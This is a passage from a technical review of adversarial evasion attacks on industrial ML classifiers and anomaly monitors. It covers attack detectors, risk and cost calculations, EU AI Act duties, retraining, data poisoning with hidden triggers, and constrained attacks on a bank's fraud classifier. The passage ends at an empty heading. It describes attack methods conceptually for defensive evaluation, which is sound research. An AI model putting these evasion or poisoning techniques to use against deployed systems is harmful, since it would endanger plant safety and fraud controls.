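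This is a problem for a repository that links attacks to countermeasures. An entry that recommends JPEG compression would help against DeepFool but be useless against PGD, and an operator can't tell from a detector's flag which attack the intruder used. The study found no clear mapping between types of attack and defences. It recommends adversarial training as the most consistent defence, but its text gives no accuracy for it. The partners designed the attacks against the original classifier, so it is also unclear whether they tested the adversarially trained one against attacks designed for it. A more useful repository would link responses to what an operator can observe, such as "flagged image, part touches a baby's mouth", without specifying the attack.

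### A detector for shaver images

The project also built an attack detector that does not use explanation scores. In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) place a model in front of the inspection classifier to check whether an image has been altered. They tested it on 1,194 images of a decorative shaver part, some of them attacked with PGD.

Their best feature is the structural similarity between each image and a plain white one. This measure normally compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. A white image has no contrast or structure, so the result depends only on the photograph's brightness and contrast, and falls as the contrast rises. PGD adds fine noise to smooth surfaces, which should raise the contrast from pixel to pixel and so lower the similarity.

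The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then grouped the images without labels showing which were attacked. It places an image in the core of a group if at least ten images lie close to it, and treats isolated images as noise. With the similarity measure, it formed two groups that matched the attacked and unattacked images with at most one error.

The experiment tested an easy case. It used a single attack, and Rožanec and colleagues acknowledge that people could tell the altered images from the originals. Attacked images were also common enough to form a group. On a production line with ten attacks among 10,000 images, they might all end up as noise, together with photographs of dusty or badly lit parts. Even if they formed a group, someone would have to inspect it to learn what it contained.

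One part of the published results can't be right. *K*-means, another clustering algorithm, separated the two classes perfectly on every feature set, but two models trained on the correct labels, including logistic regression, did hardly better than guessing. With two clusters, *k*-means divides the data by a flat boundary, or by a single threshold if there is only one feature. Logistic regression can learn the same boundary, and the labels help it do so. The trained models' near-zero scores probably come from an evaluation error, so they aren't evidence that clustering is better than supervised detection.

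### Measuring an attack's impact and complexity

To estimate risk, an operator needs to know how often an attack works and how hard it is to carry out. Sandeepa, Senevirathna and colleagues, in *From Opacity to Clarity*, a study led by University College Dublin, propose a measure for each. Let $A$ be a set of attacked inputs, $x'$ an attacked input, $x$ its original and $F$ the classifier. Then

$$\text{Impact} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x' \in A} \mathbf{1}[\,F(x') \neq F(x)\,], \qquad \text{Complexity} = t_{\text{cpu}} \times N_{\text{adv}} .$$

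Impact is the share of attacked inputs whose predicted class changes. Complexity is the computing time $t_{\text{cpu}}$ multiplied by the number of attacked inputs $N_{\text{adv}}$. The paper defines $t_{\text{cpu}}$ as a total, but the product makes sense only if $t_{\text{cpu}}$ is the time for one input.

The group trained three classifiers on 279 records to identify the type of activity behind network traffic, and tested them on another 103. They generated FGSM attacks against one of the classifiers, a neural network, and used the same altered records as a transfer attack on the other two.

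| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Published impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 96% | 71% | 29% |
| LightGBM | 94% | 72% | 28% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 54% | 45% |

The published impacts nearly equal the error rates under attack, which are 29%, 28% and 46%. If the group counted errors instead of changed predictions, its figures include records that the classifiers got wrong before the attack. Accuracy fell by less than these figures, by 25, 22 and 40 percentage points. With only 103 test records, the small difference between the neural network and LightGBM is not meaningful, but XGBoost looks more vulnerable.

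The complexity is the same for all three classifiers, 37.86 microseconds, because the attack was computed only once. If that is the time for one record, an attacker could prepare all 103 in about four milliseconds, but computing time is a poor measure of the real effort. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, argues that published attacks ignore the steps before the exploitation phase, such as reconnaissance. To alter a soother image, an intruder would first have to enter the plant network, reach the camera and learn something about the classifier. These steps may take weeks, and ordinary security tools could stop the attack at any of them. The paper also shows that some simple detection techniques can prevent existing attacks before they start.

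Sandeepa and colleagues also compared average SHAP values before and after the attack. In the neural network, the importance of the UDP network protocol fell by about 16%, while that of TCP almost doubled. They suggest using such shifts to detect evasion, but they don't report a detection rate. The comparison is also between a fully attacked set and a clean one. If an attack doubles a feature's importance in 10 of 10,000 records, the average over all of them rises by only 0.1%, which no operator would notice. The group acknowledges that the effect depends on how often the attacker strikes. Monitoring average SHAP values might reveal a large number of attacks, but detecting a single altered part would require a score for each input.

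### How a flag changes the estimate

Sandeepa and colleagues' "impact" is a success rate. In a risk estimate, it belongs on the side of likelihood, because impact there means the harm that follows. The expected loss from releasing a flagged part without checking it is

$$p \times s \times L,$$

where $p$ is the operator's confidence that the part's image was attacked, $s$ the chance that such an attack fooled the classifier, and $L$ the loss if it did. A flag changes only $p$. The detector's suspicion score isn't a value for $p$, since that also depends on how common attacks are.

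An invented plant has the same numbers as the alarm calculation for tree ensembles: 10,000 images a day, 10 of them attacked, and a detector that flags 90% of attacked images and 5% of normal ones. A flag therefore gives a confidence of 1.8% that the image was attacked, or odds of 18 to 999. A second camera on a separate network then photographs the part, and its classifier disagrees with the first. Suppose this happens for 80% of attacked images and 1% of normal ones, whether or not the detector flagged them. A disagreement is then 80 times as likely for an attacked image as for a normal one, which raises the odds to 1,440 to 999, or a confidence of 59%.

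Let $s$ be 60% and $L$ be €2,000. An operator can check a part for €3 or switch the line to manual inspection for an hour at a cost of €500. Assume that an intruder who has altered this image would get one harmful part past both the classifier and the detector within the next hour.

| Evidence | Confidence in an attack | Expected loss from releasing this part | Expected loss over the next hour | Response |
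|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | €1.20 | €2 | Release the part |
| Flag | 1.8% | €21 | €35 | Hold the part and ask an operator |
| Flag, and second camera disagrees | 59% | €708 | €1,181 | Also fall back to manual inspection |

A check costs €3 and is worthwhile when the confidence exceeds 0.25%, so the operator should examine flagged parts even though 98% of the alarms are false. Switching the whole line to manual inspection is justified only at a confidence of at least 25%. Evidence from the second camera justifies the switch, but a second flag from the same detector would not. If a harmless scratch caused the first flag, a second photograph of the same part would probably trigger another one.

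Holding the part is also sensible whatever caused the flag. In his 2022 presentation, Soldatos lists heat, humidity, electrical noise, imprecise sensors and dying batteries as threats to industrial data, alongside attacks. An operator can examine the held part first and look for the cause afterwards. Whether to fall back on manual inspection, however, depends on the cause. It helps if the camera is at fault, but not if the supplier has started delivering plastic of another colour, which the classifier has to learn.

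Retraining should therefore come last, after the operator has determined the part's correct class and the cause of the flag. If a plant retrained on every flagged image, most of the added examples would show scratches or bad lighting rather than attacks.

### What the detector saves and what it costs

The same numbers can be used to decide whether the detector is worth running. Without it, 10 attacks a day with a 60% success rate cause six losses of €2,000 each, or €12,000 a day. With it, one attack a day goes unflagged and costs €1,200 on average, and staff review the 9 flagged attacks and about 500 normal parts. The second column assumes one attack every ten days, or 0.1 a day.

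| Average cost per day | 10 attacks a day | One attack every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Without a detector | €12,000 | €120 |
| Missed attacks with the detector | €1,200 | €12 |
| Reviews at €3 each | €1,526 | €1,500 |
| Total with the detector | €2,726 | €1,512 |

In the first case, the detector cuts the daily cost from €12,000 to about €2,700. In the second, it raises the cost from €120 to about €1,500, because false alarms cost as much as in the first case and there are only small attack losses to prevent. Costs are the same with or without the detector at about 1.4 attacks a day. Few operators know their attack rate that precisely, and most have probably never confirmed an evasion attack.

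Lowering the false positive rate changes the result more than anything else the operator can control. At 0.1% instead of 5%, reviews of normal parts cost €30 a day, and the detector pays for itself if attacks happen at least once every 36 days or so. With one attack every ten days, the total cost would be about €42 a day, compared with €120 without a detector.

The size of the loss matters as much as the frequency of attacks. If each successful attack cost €200,000 instead of €2,000, one attack every ten days would cost an average of €12,000 a day without a detector and about €2,700 with one. These are the same figures as in the first column. A detector could therefore be justified at a plant that makes soothers but not at one that makes decorative caps, even if both faced the same rare attacks.

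The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **Reviewers are always right.** If they recognised only 80% of the flagged attacks, the total with 10 attacks a day would rise from about €2,700 to €4,900.
- **A false alarm costs only the review.** A held part that delays an order or stops the line would cost more.
- **The detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often.** ML-LOO's results on images show that detection can depend strongly on how confidently the classifier errs.
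- **Attackers don't respond to the detector.** If adaptive attacks lowered the detection rate to 10%, the total would be about €12,300, slightly more than without a detector. With 10 attacks a day, the detector has to catch at least 12.5% of them to pay for its false alarms.
- **Computing is free.** For tabular data at this volume, that is nearly true. At the 140 milliseconds per record that Tolay measured for a random forest, TreeSHAP would need about 23 minutes a day.

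Some of the 500 "false" alarms may also reveal a loose camera or a real defect, a benefit the calculation leaves out. An operator could estimate this benefit before any attack occurs by running the detector for a few weeks and recording what the reviewers find.

### Guidance and the EU's robustness duty

Official guidance also treats attacks as one risk among several. The European Defence Agency's risk guideline includes hazards such as wrong test data and a wrong system architecture. The cybersecurity guideline of AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, contains a self-assessment questionnaire and a section of measures against attacks that exploit flaws in AI systems. These guidelines help an operator avoid overlooking a threat, but the operator still has to supply the attack rate, the detection rate and the loss.

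In the European Union, some operators will also have a legal duty. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much like the estimate above. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. They must also resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err.

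A detector with a fallback to manual inspection could help a provider meet this duty. The article doesn't prescribe explanation scores or any other technique, and it sets no minimum detection rate. The provider would have to show that its measures suit the circumstances and the risks, and a detection rate measured only on standard PGD attacks would be weak evidence of that.

The duty covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under listed EU product laws, if those laws require an independent body to assess the product, as they do for medical devices, for example. The second is systems with listed uses, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, or the assessment of a person's creditworthiness. The creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A classifier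 that checks logos on shavers would normally fall outside both groups. Inspecting soothers is more sensitive, but a system that inspects a product in the factory isn't automatically a safety component of that product.

The main responsibility lies with the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. A manufacturer that builds a high-risk system for its own use is also a provider. A company that buys one is a deployer, whose duties include following the instructions and monitoring the system's performance.

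These rules don't apply yet. The Act originally set their start dates as August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

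The cost calculation can't replace the assessment that the Act requires, because it counts the plant's own losses, while the Act covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. With one attack every ten days, switching the detector off saves the plant about €1,400 a day. If an attack that succeeds as a result could injure a child, the provider of a high-risk system couldn't justify that decision by the average saving alone.

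## Industrial anomaly detectors: retraining on a small set of attacks

A plant that has confirmed a few evasion attacks can use them to harden its classifier or to train a separate detector. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) tested the second option in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*. They found that most existing detectors failed when they had to work for any model and any attack, while a detector trained on weak attacks did well.

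The classifiers under attack were alarm systems that label each record as normal or anomalous. An evasion attack makes an anomaly pass as normal. Below, "monitor" means such an alarm system, and "detector" still means a check for evasion attacks.

### A charging station and a clean room

The first data set describes sessions at an electric vehicle charging station, with six features such as energy used, fee and duration. The original records were all benign, so earlier researchers altered 20% of them at random and labelled those as anomalies. The second data set comes from a test rig that imitates a clean room for making computer chips, with 11 features from sensors, lamps and controls. Its anomalies include high temperatures and excess gas. Its labels came from an unsupervised model trained on benign data, so a monitor trained on them learns to reproduce that model's labels, including any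 errors.

The group tested six monitors, of which four were tree ensembles and two were neural networks. The attacker knows nothing about the monitor's design but has its training and test data, which is enough to mount a transfer attack using a small neural network as the substitute model. The group used PGD and three related attacks designed to transfer better. MIFGSM smooths the direction of successive steps, TIM optimises over shifted copies of the input, and DIM varies the input at random.

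The attacks changed only continuous features. They kept each feature within its valid range but did not keep the features consistent with one another, so an altered session could combine a small amount of energy with a high fee.

### How far detection fell

The table gives the share of anomalies that each monitor still recognised under PGD.

| Monitor | Charging, no attack | $\epsilon$ = 0.31 | $\epsilon$ = 0.91 | Clean room, no attack | $\epsilon$ = 0.31 | $\epsilon$ = 0.91 |
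|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 92% | 69% | 51% | 98% | 85% | 75% |
| LightGBM | 89% | 66% | 48% | 96% | 85% | 68% |
| Random forest | 91% | 68% | 50% | 96% | 84% | 66% |
| XGBoost | 91% | 69% | 50% | 97% | 81% | 68% |
| Smaller network (MLP) | 93% | 79% | 62% | 58% | 56% | 49% |
| Deeper network (DNN) | 73% | 60% | 50% | 48% | 49% | 47% |

On the charging data, the tree ensembles missed about a tenth of the anomalies without an attack and about a third at an attack budget of 0.31. DIM reduced detection much less on this data, and CatBoost still caught 88% of the anomalies at the same budget. The two networks' detection rates barely changed on the clean-room data, but they missed around half of the anomalies even without an attack, so their stability is no reason to prefer them.

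The paper's separate table of attack success rates gives only about 4.7% for CatBoost on the charging data at a budget of 0.31, although the model missed about 30% of the altered anomalies. The lower figure would make sense if the researchers divided the missed anomalies by all test records, instead of by the anomalies alone as their formula requires. The discrepancy affects the paper's advice that evasion becomes threatening above a budget of 0.11, where the reported success rate is around 2%. At that budget, CatBoost already missed 15% to 17% of anomalies under the three stronger attacks, twice as many as without an attack.

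Other industrial models fail under much smaller changes. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, attacked networks that diagnose faults in the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant. A transfer attack with a budget of 0.03 standard deviations cut one network's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.54. The two studies scale their data differently, but the number of inputs probably explains part of the gap. A charging session has only six numbers, while each Tennessee Eastman input has 1,664 (52 sensor values at 32 points in time), and tiny shifts can add up across that many.

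With a budget as large as 0.91, some of the "missed" anomalies may be correct answers, depending on whether the attacker changed the process or only its record. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* points out that an excessive change can turn an attack record into a truly normal one with no effect on the plant, and a monitor is right to call such a record normal. If the attacker only falsifies a sensor reading, the room stays hot whatever the record shows, so calling the record normal is still a miss.

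### Detectors that had seen no attacks

Many of the detectors that Meskini and colleagues tried change the input slightly and check whether the monitor's output changes. One rounds each feature to one of 16 levels. A scaled reading of 0.52 becomes 8/15, or 0.533, and so does the same reading after an attacker raises it to 0.55. Because the rounding removes the attacker's change, the monitor should return to the output it would have given without the attack.

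The detector measures the change between the two sets of probabilities by their Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

and flags the record if it exceeds 0.1. If the monitor gives "normal" a probability of 0.90 before rounding and 0.70 after it, the divergence is 0.116 and the detector flags the record. A fall to 0.80 gives 0.037 and passes.

The table gives the range of F1 scores across attacks and monitors.

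| Detector | Charging | Clean room |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, smoothing and binning (seven versions) | 0.08–0.52 | 0–0.79 |
| MANDA and a simpler version | 0.22–0.47 | 0–0.64 |
| Isolation forest | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Reconstruction by a generative network | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| Neural network trained on attacks | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
| CatBoost trained on attacks | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |

MANDA, designed for network traffic, checks whether a monitor's output fits the surrounding data and how much the monitor's confidence varies under small input changes. Rounding XGBoost's inputs gave the best score without attack training, 0.79. The same rounding scored only 0.14 with the random forest, so an operator couldn't rely on it after changing the monitor.

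The monitors' results suggest why the transformations failed. After rounding to 16 levels, every monitor's F1 on the charging data fell to between 0.26 and 0.28. A monitor that called every record anomalous would score about 0.27, because the published rates imply that about 16% of the test records were anomalies. Rounding probably changed the monitors' answers on ordinary records as well as attacked ones, so a changed answer was not a useful sign of attack.

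The failure is a problem because a plant may have no attack examples to train on. *DODEM* (2023), a proposal for defending industrial sensor networks, recommends training on clean data for this reason. The autoencoder on SHAP scores for IoT traffic was also trained without attacks and did far better than the isolation forest here, but the studies used different data and attacks, so the explanation scores may not be the reason.

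### Learning from weak attacks

The two successful detectors are separate models trained to distinguish clean records from altered ones. Meskini and colleagues trained them on attacks with budgets between 0.003 and 0.3 to limit the resources needed for training, and left the monitors unchanged. The attacks on the monitors had budgets of up to 0.91, three times the largest in the training set. One CatBoost detector was trained on PGD and TIM attacks and another on MIFGSM and TIM. They scored 0.95 and 0.99 against DIM, which was not in either training set.

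That is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because all four attacks are gradient methods and all appear to come from the same kind of substitute network. On the clean-room data, MIFGSM and PGD gave identical detection rates for five of the six monitors at every budget but one, so training a detector on PGD in effect trains it on MIFGSM too. The group left attacks that don't use gradients to future work, and it didn't test an attacker who targets the detector.

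A score of 0.99 may also be due to unrounded values in the attacks. Sensors report in fixed steps, such as tenths of a degree, but a gradient attack can produce a value between two steps. A detector could then recognise the altered record by its decimals. A real attacker would round the values, and the researchers could repeat the test with rounded values.

The false positive rate also can't be determined from F1 alone. If half of the test records were attacked and the detector's precision equalled its detection rate, an F1 of 0.99 would mean a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms on 10,000 records that included only ten attacks.

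Running the detectors takes little computing. Meskini and colleagues report processor use of 2.5% to 3%, less than 0.0001 seconds of execution time and less than 0.00004 kilowatt-hours of energy. The time and energy figures can't describe the same piece of work, since at those limits the processor would draw 1.4 megawatts. The execution time still supports the claim that the check is fast enough for live use. They didn't measure how much computing retraining takes, and they call their training set small without giving its size.

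### Why small changes may teach more than large ones

Suppose a detector scores each record by how unusual it is, and clean records score between 0 and 1, weak attacks around 2 and strong attacks around 6. A detector trained on strong attacks can set its threshold at 3 and make no mistakes in training, but it will then miss every weak attack. A detector trained on weak attacks has to set its threshold between 1 and 2, so it also catches the strong attacks.

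Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in images in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They attached a small detector network to the middle layers of an image classifier. Detectors trained on small changes worked reasonably well on larger ones from the same attack, but those trained on large changes did poorly on small ones. The Málaga study is consistent with this, but it didn't include a second detector trained on strong attacks for comparison.

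The changes an attack makes can also be too small for a detector to learn from. In one of Metzen and colleagues' tests on larger photographs, a detector trained on the weakest version of an attack did no better than guessing. A detector trained on changes three times as large recognised the weak attacks with 78% accuracy, so they were detectable even though training on them alone had failed. Training on a range of strengths is therefore safer than training only on the smallest possible changes.

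The argument doesn't extend to hardening the classifier itself, because a larger change makes an altered record easier to detect but the right answer harder to recover. When Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained a fault classifier on attacks with a budget of 0.1, it remained vulnerable to attacks with budgets of both 0.05 and 0.2.

### What adversarial training costs a plant

*Detection of Adversarial Attacks Using Deep Learning* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2025) names two limits of adversarial training for industrial monitors. Training takes longer because the trainer has to generate new attacks in every pass through the data. With a ten-step PGD attack, each training step needs roughly eleven rounds of gradient computation instead of one. Adversarial training also blurs the boundary between normal and anomalous records, so the monitor gets worse at ordinary anomaly detection.

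Adversarial training also lowered the monitor's F1 score on ordinary anomalies in two standard data sets. On the Tennessee Eastman Process, F1 fell from 0.929 to 0.707. If precision and detection rate were equal, the monitor would miss 29% of ordinary anomalies after the training, up from 7%. On SWaT, recorded at a water treatment test plant, F1 fell from 0.972 to 0.923.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues found a similar loss on the Tennessee Eastman Process, and their results show what it depends on.

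| Training of the fault classifier | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 |
| FGSM, one budget (0.1) | 0.90 |
| FGSM, budgets up to 0.3 | 0.78 |
| PGD, one budget (0.1) | 0.78 |
| PGD, budgets up to 0.3 | 0.77 |
| FGSM, one budget, with inputs rounded to 256 levels | 0.89 |

Training against FGSM at one budget does not reduce accuracy on clean data, but it protects only against attacks near that budget. Broader protection lowers clean accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Rounding the inputs seems to avoid this loss, though it was a weak defence against PGD with large budgets. Its results under FGSM also look suspicious, because one network's accuracy was 0.83 at a budget of 0.015 and 0.84 at 0.30. When a twentyfold increase in attack strength does not lower accuracy, the attack has often lost a usable gradient, and an adaptive attacker might still evade the detector.

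For a plant, the accuracy lost on clean data can outweigh the protection from retraining. One of the unprotected networks had an accuracy of 0.89 on clean inputs and 0.54 under FGSM with a budget of 0.03. The retrained version scored about 0.77 on both, so its average accuracy is higher only if more than 34% of inputs are attacked. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to about 5%, which is still far above the attack rate most plants would expect.

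### Training on explanations instead

Perales Gómez and colleagues add a separate detector and leave the monitor unchanged. They apply interpretability methods to the time series, extract features from the results, and train a deep network to separate attacked from unattacked samples. They designed the framework for the constrained devices common in industry.

The explanation-based detector took around 42.5% less time to train than adversarial training for the Tennessee Eastman Process and 90% less for SWaT. It was slower in use because it computes an explanation for each input, but it was still fast enough for real time. A plant can do adversarial training overnight on a rented server, whereas the small device on the production line has to compute every explanation itself. An operator who retrains weekly and takes one reading a minute would therefore prefer the explanation-based detector,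 but one who retrains yearly and takes thousands of readings a second might not.

Keeping the monitor unchanged preserves its F1, but the detector adds false alarms, which a fair comparison must include. The Málaga detector reads raw records and computes no explanations. Running it and an explanation-based detector on the same plant data would show whether the explanation features justify the extra computation.

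Two of the same researchers have since worked on the explanations. In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) argue that conventional methods give less precise explanations because they neglect the order of readings in time. They propose Shapley values designed for time series.

### Retraining step by step

A plant can retrain the monitor, the detector or both. The procedure is nearly the same, but the labels differ. Retraining the monitor requires each record's correct class, as in the min-max objective of adversarial training, while retraining the detector requires a label for whether somebody altered the record.

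| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Confirm the flag and label the record | Engineering judgment; experiments show the harm from wrong labels |
| Generate variants of the attack | Experiments on images and a simulated plant |
| Mix them with clean data | Experiments with an equal mix; the best ratio is unknown |
| Test on clean and attacked records | Experiments show that either result can get worse |
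| Recompute the detector's reference scores | Follows from how the scores work |
| Release gradually | Engineering judgment |

Flags can be hard to confirm. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) note in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that anomaly detectors based on machine learning don't identify the manipulated sensor or actuator, so operators struggle to find the cause. Confirmation should come from outside the model, such as from a second sensor or a maintenance log, because a model trained on its own labels will repeat its mistakes.

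Captured attacks alone aren't enough, so the plant should also generate variants at several strengths, aimed at the current model. Metzen and colleagues found that an attacker who targeted both the classifier and a fixed detector could push detection close to chance while reducing the classifier's accuracy to below 30%. They then trained a detector on attacks that were regenerated throughout training to target its current version. Its accuracy against the same kind of attacker stayed above 70%. In *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*, García, García and colleagues (2025) also add controlled noise to the attacked images to help an inspection model cope with changing factory conditions.

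Each variant's label needs to be checked to make sure it is still correct. If the program weakens a recorded attack until it can no longer affect the process, training the monitor to flag it as an anomaly will produce false alarms.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues retrained on equal amounts of clean and attacked data. Because half of the training records are attacks, a detector output of 0.5 doesn't mean an even chance of attack once it is deployed. The operator has to set the threshold on ordinary plant data.

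The tests need clean records and attacks that were not used in training, including attacks generated against the new model. The operator should decide beforehand how much performance on clean records it is willing to lose, since a large gain against attacks can make an excessive loss look acceptable. The new model can then run alongside the old one on live inputs without controlling anything, and take over one line or machine at a time. How quickly this can happen depends partly on how long it takes to obtain labels and release a model, as the bank's classifier illustrates.

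### New reference scores for the new model

A retrained model gives different explanations for the same records. In a linear monitor, a feature's score is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the mean. If retraining changes the coefficients for vibration and temperature, the same normal readings, all within one unit of their means, can get different scores.

| | Vibration | Temperature |
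|---|---|---|
| Coefficient before retraining | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Normal range of scores before | −0.50 to 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Coefficient after retraining | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Normal range of scores after | −0.30 to 0.30 | −0.25 to 0.25 |

If the detector keeps the old ranges, it misses attacks and raises false alarms. An attacked vibration reading 1.4 units from the mean now scores 0.42 and passes, although it is well outside the new range. A normal temperature 0.8 units from the mean scores 0.20 and triggers a false alarm. Any detector trained on the old scores can make both errors, whether it uses ranges, an autoencoder or a neural network.

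The operator therefore has to recompute the scores of clean records with the new model, refit the detector and choose a new threshold. The clean records shouldn't come from the training set, because the scores may be different for records the model was trained on. There must also be enough clean records, since a threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate depends on a single record if there are 1,000 of them and on 50 if there are 50,000.

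A detector that reads raw records, like the one from Málaga, avoids the shift in explanations but still needs to be checked again, because attacks on the new model may look different. Sometimes the detector needs only a new threshold. In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), a detector trained on FGSM ranked even the weakest PGD images above clean ones, but gave nearly all of these PGD images probabilities below the fixed threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would have caught many of them without further training.

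### False alarms and planted data

Even careful reviewers can add many wrong labels to the training set. In the example with 10 attacks among 10,000 inputs, a detector with a 5% false positive rate flags 9 attacks and about 500 normal inputs a day. If reviewers wrongly confirm 2% of the false alarms, they add 10 ordinary records to the 9 real attacks, so more than half of the records added as attacks are mislabelled. A detector trained on these records learns to flag more ordinary inputs like the mislabelled ones. A second reviewer who makes mistakes at the same rate, independently of the first, would cut the wrong labels to about one every five days.

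The opposite mistake is to include attacks in the normal training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 11 monitors that learn only from normal SWaT records. One test added attack records amounting to 1% to 10% of the normal training data, and a separate test added random noise to some normal records. The noise had little effect. The attack records did more harm, particularly to monitors that compare a record with its neighbours, probably because later attacks then have a close neighbour that counts as normal. A monitor's performance on clean data didn't predict how well it would withstand contamination.

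A 1% share is easy to reach by accident. Here it is about 2,770 records, which a plant logging one record a second would collect in 46 minutes, so a single unlabelled attack period could be enough. Ozbek and colleagues also kept planted records out of the data used to set thresholds. They acknowledge that this may be optimistic, since the same labelling error could contaminate both sets.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) examines how an attacker can also cause such errors on purpose when a detector is regularly retrained. This doesn't always work. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), poisoning failed for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT data set against an autoencoder that was repeatedly retrained on that data. The attacker in that study had to build up the poison with an algorithm, whereas Ozbek and colleagues placed recorded attacks directly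 into the training data. A plant is closer to the second case if an intruder can edit its archive.

Correct labels don't rule out poisoning either. *BadSAD* (2024) describes an attack on image-based anomaly detection that hides subtle triggers in normal training images, so a reviewer who checks only the label would approve them. A plant can limit the damage by recording where each training example came from, capping the share that any one camera or sensor contributes, and keeping a set of old, verified records that retraining can't change. If a new model does worse on those records than its predecessor, the operator can go back to the old model while looking for the cause. These precautions would still miss an attack whose trigger appears in none of the verified records.

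## A bank's classifier: realistic attacks and delayed retraining

BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, uses a classifier to hold suspicious transactions for manual inspection. A fraudster wants to make a transaction that the bank should reject look acceptable. In a doctoral thesis prepared with the bank, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, Simonetto (2024) examined how well such classifiers withstand realistic attacks and, separately, how delays affect retraining.

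The bank's classifier is a random forest because regulation requires the bank to be able to interpret automated decisions. For security reasons, Simonetto didn't work with the production model. He built a similar forest for the retraining study, but tested adversarial training on neural networks he trained on the bank's data. The robustness results therefore don't describe the classifier the bank runs.

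### What an attacker can change in a record

A client can choose the amount and date of a transfer, but the bank's software computes features such as the average and maximum amount over the last ten days. One extra transfer changes several of these features together, and no series of transfers can make the average larger than the maximum.

Simonetto writes such facts as four kinds of rules, which forbid any change to a feature, limit its range, set its type (a whole number, for example) or relate it to other features. He assumes that the attacker knows the model and every rule, and that the bank's system rejects any record that breaks a rule. A real attacker might have to discover the rules by trial and error.

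A public data set from the US lender Lending Club provides a rule that can be checked by hand. The monthly instalment $I$ follows from the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the number of months $T$:

$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}.$$

A loan of \$10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of \$332.14. If an attacker lowers the amount to \$8,000 but leaves the instalment alone, the record is impossible, because the formula gives an instalment of \$265.71 for that amount.

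Simonetto makes an attack obey the rule by turning the rule into a penalty, the absolute difference between the two sides of the equation, which is 66.43 here. For a rule of the form $a \le b$, the penalty is $\max(0, a-b)$. A record is valid only if all its penalties are zero. An attack can lower the penalties step by step while it searches, or repair the record by setting the instalment to \$265.71. The repaired record must still fool the classifier, and simple attacks often fail at this step.

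### Robustness under unconstrained and realistic attacks

Simonetto compared four attacks on neural networks that classify loans and botnet traffic. The first is ordinary PGD, which ignores the rules. The second passes PGD's results to a mathematical solver that looks for a valid record nearby. The third, CPGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD tries to raise. The fourth, MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with copies of the original record, mixes and mutates them over many generations, and keeps those that fool the classifier with small changes and low penalties.

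| Attack | Loans, fooled the network | Loans, with a valid record | Botnet, fooled the network | Botnet, with a valid record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD and solver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CPGD | 22% | 10% | 18% | 0% |
| MOEVA | 99.9% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

MOEVA fooled the loan model with valid records in 97% of cases. PGD produced no valid records that fooled it, so a bank that tested with PGD alone and discarded the invalid records would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't be fooled. Even if the bank counted the invalid records, it would underestimate the risk, because PGD's success rate would still be only 22%.

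An unconstrained test can also make a model look weaker than it is, because it leaves out rules that limit a real attacker. In a later experiment on botnet traffic, one network recognised 41% of malicious records under a realistic attack that obeyed all 360 rules. When Simonetto dropped 324 of the rules, the network recognised only 2%. But with all the rules in force and ten times as many search steps, it recognised none.

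MOEVA needs no gradients, so it also works on random forests. Its success rate on the loan records was 42% against a forest and 97% against the neural network. Simonetto later combined it with a faster gradient attack to make CAA (constrained adaptive attack), which tries the gradient attack first and uses MOEVA only on the records where that fails. Under CAA, the share of bad loans that another forest detected fell from 64% to 22%. Transfer attacks prepared on neural networks lowered that share to 5%, but this figure comes from the most successful of five substitute networks, and an attacker couldn't know in advance which one that would be.

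### What retraining and adversarial training gained

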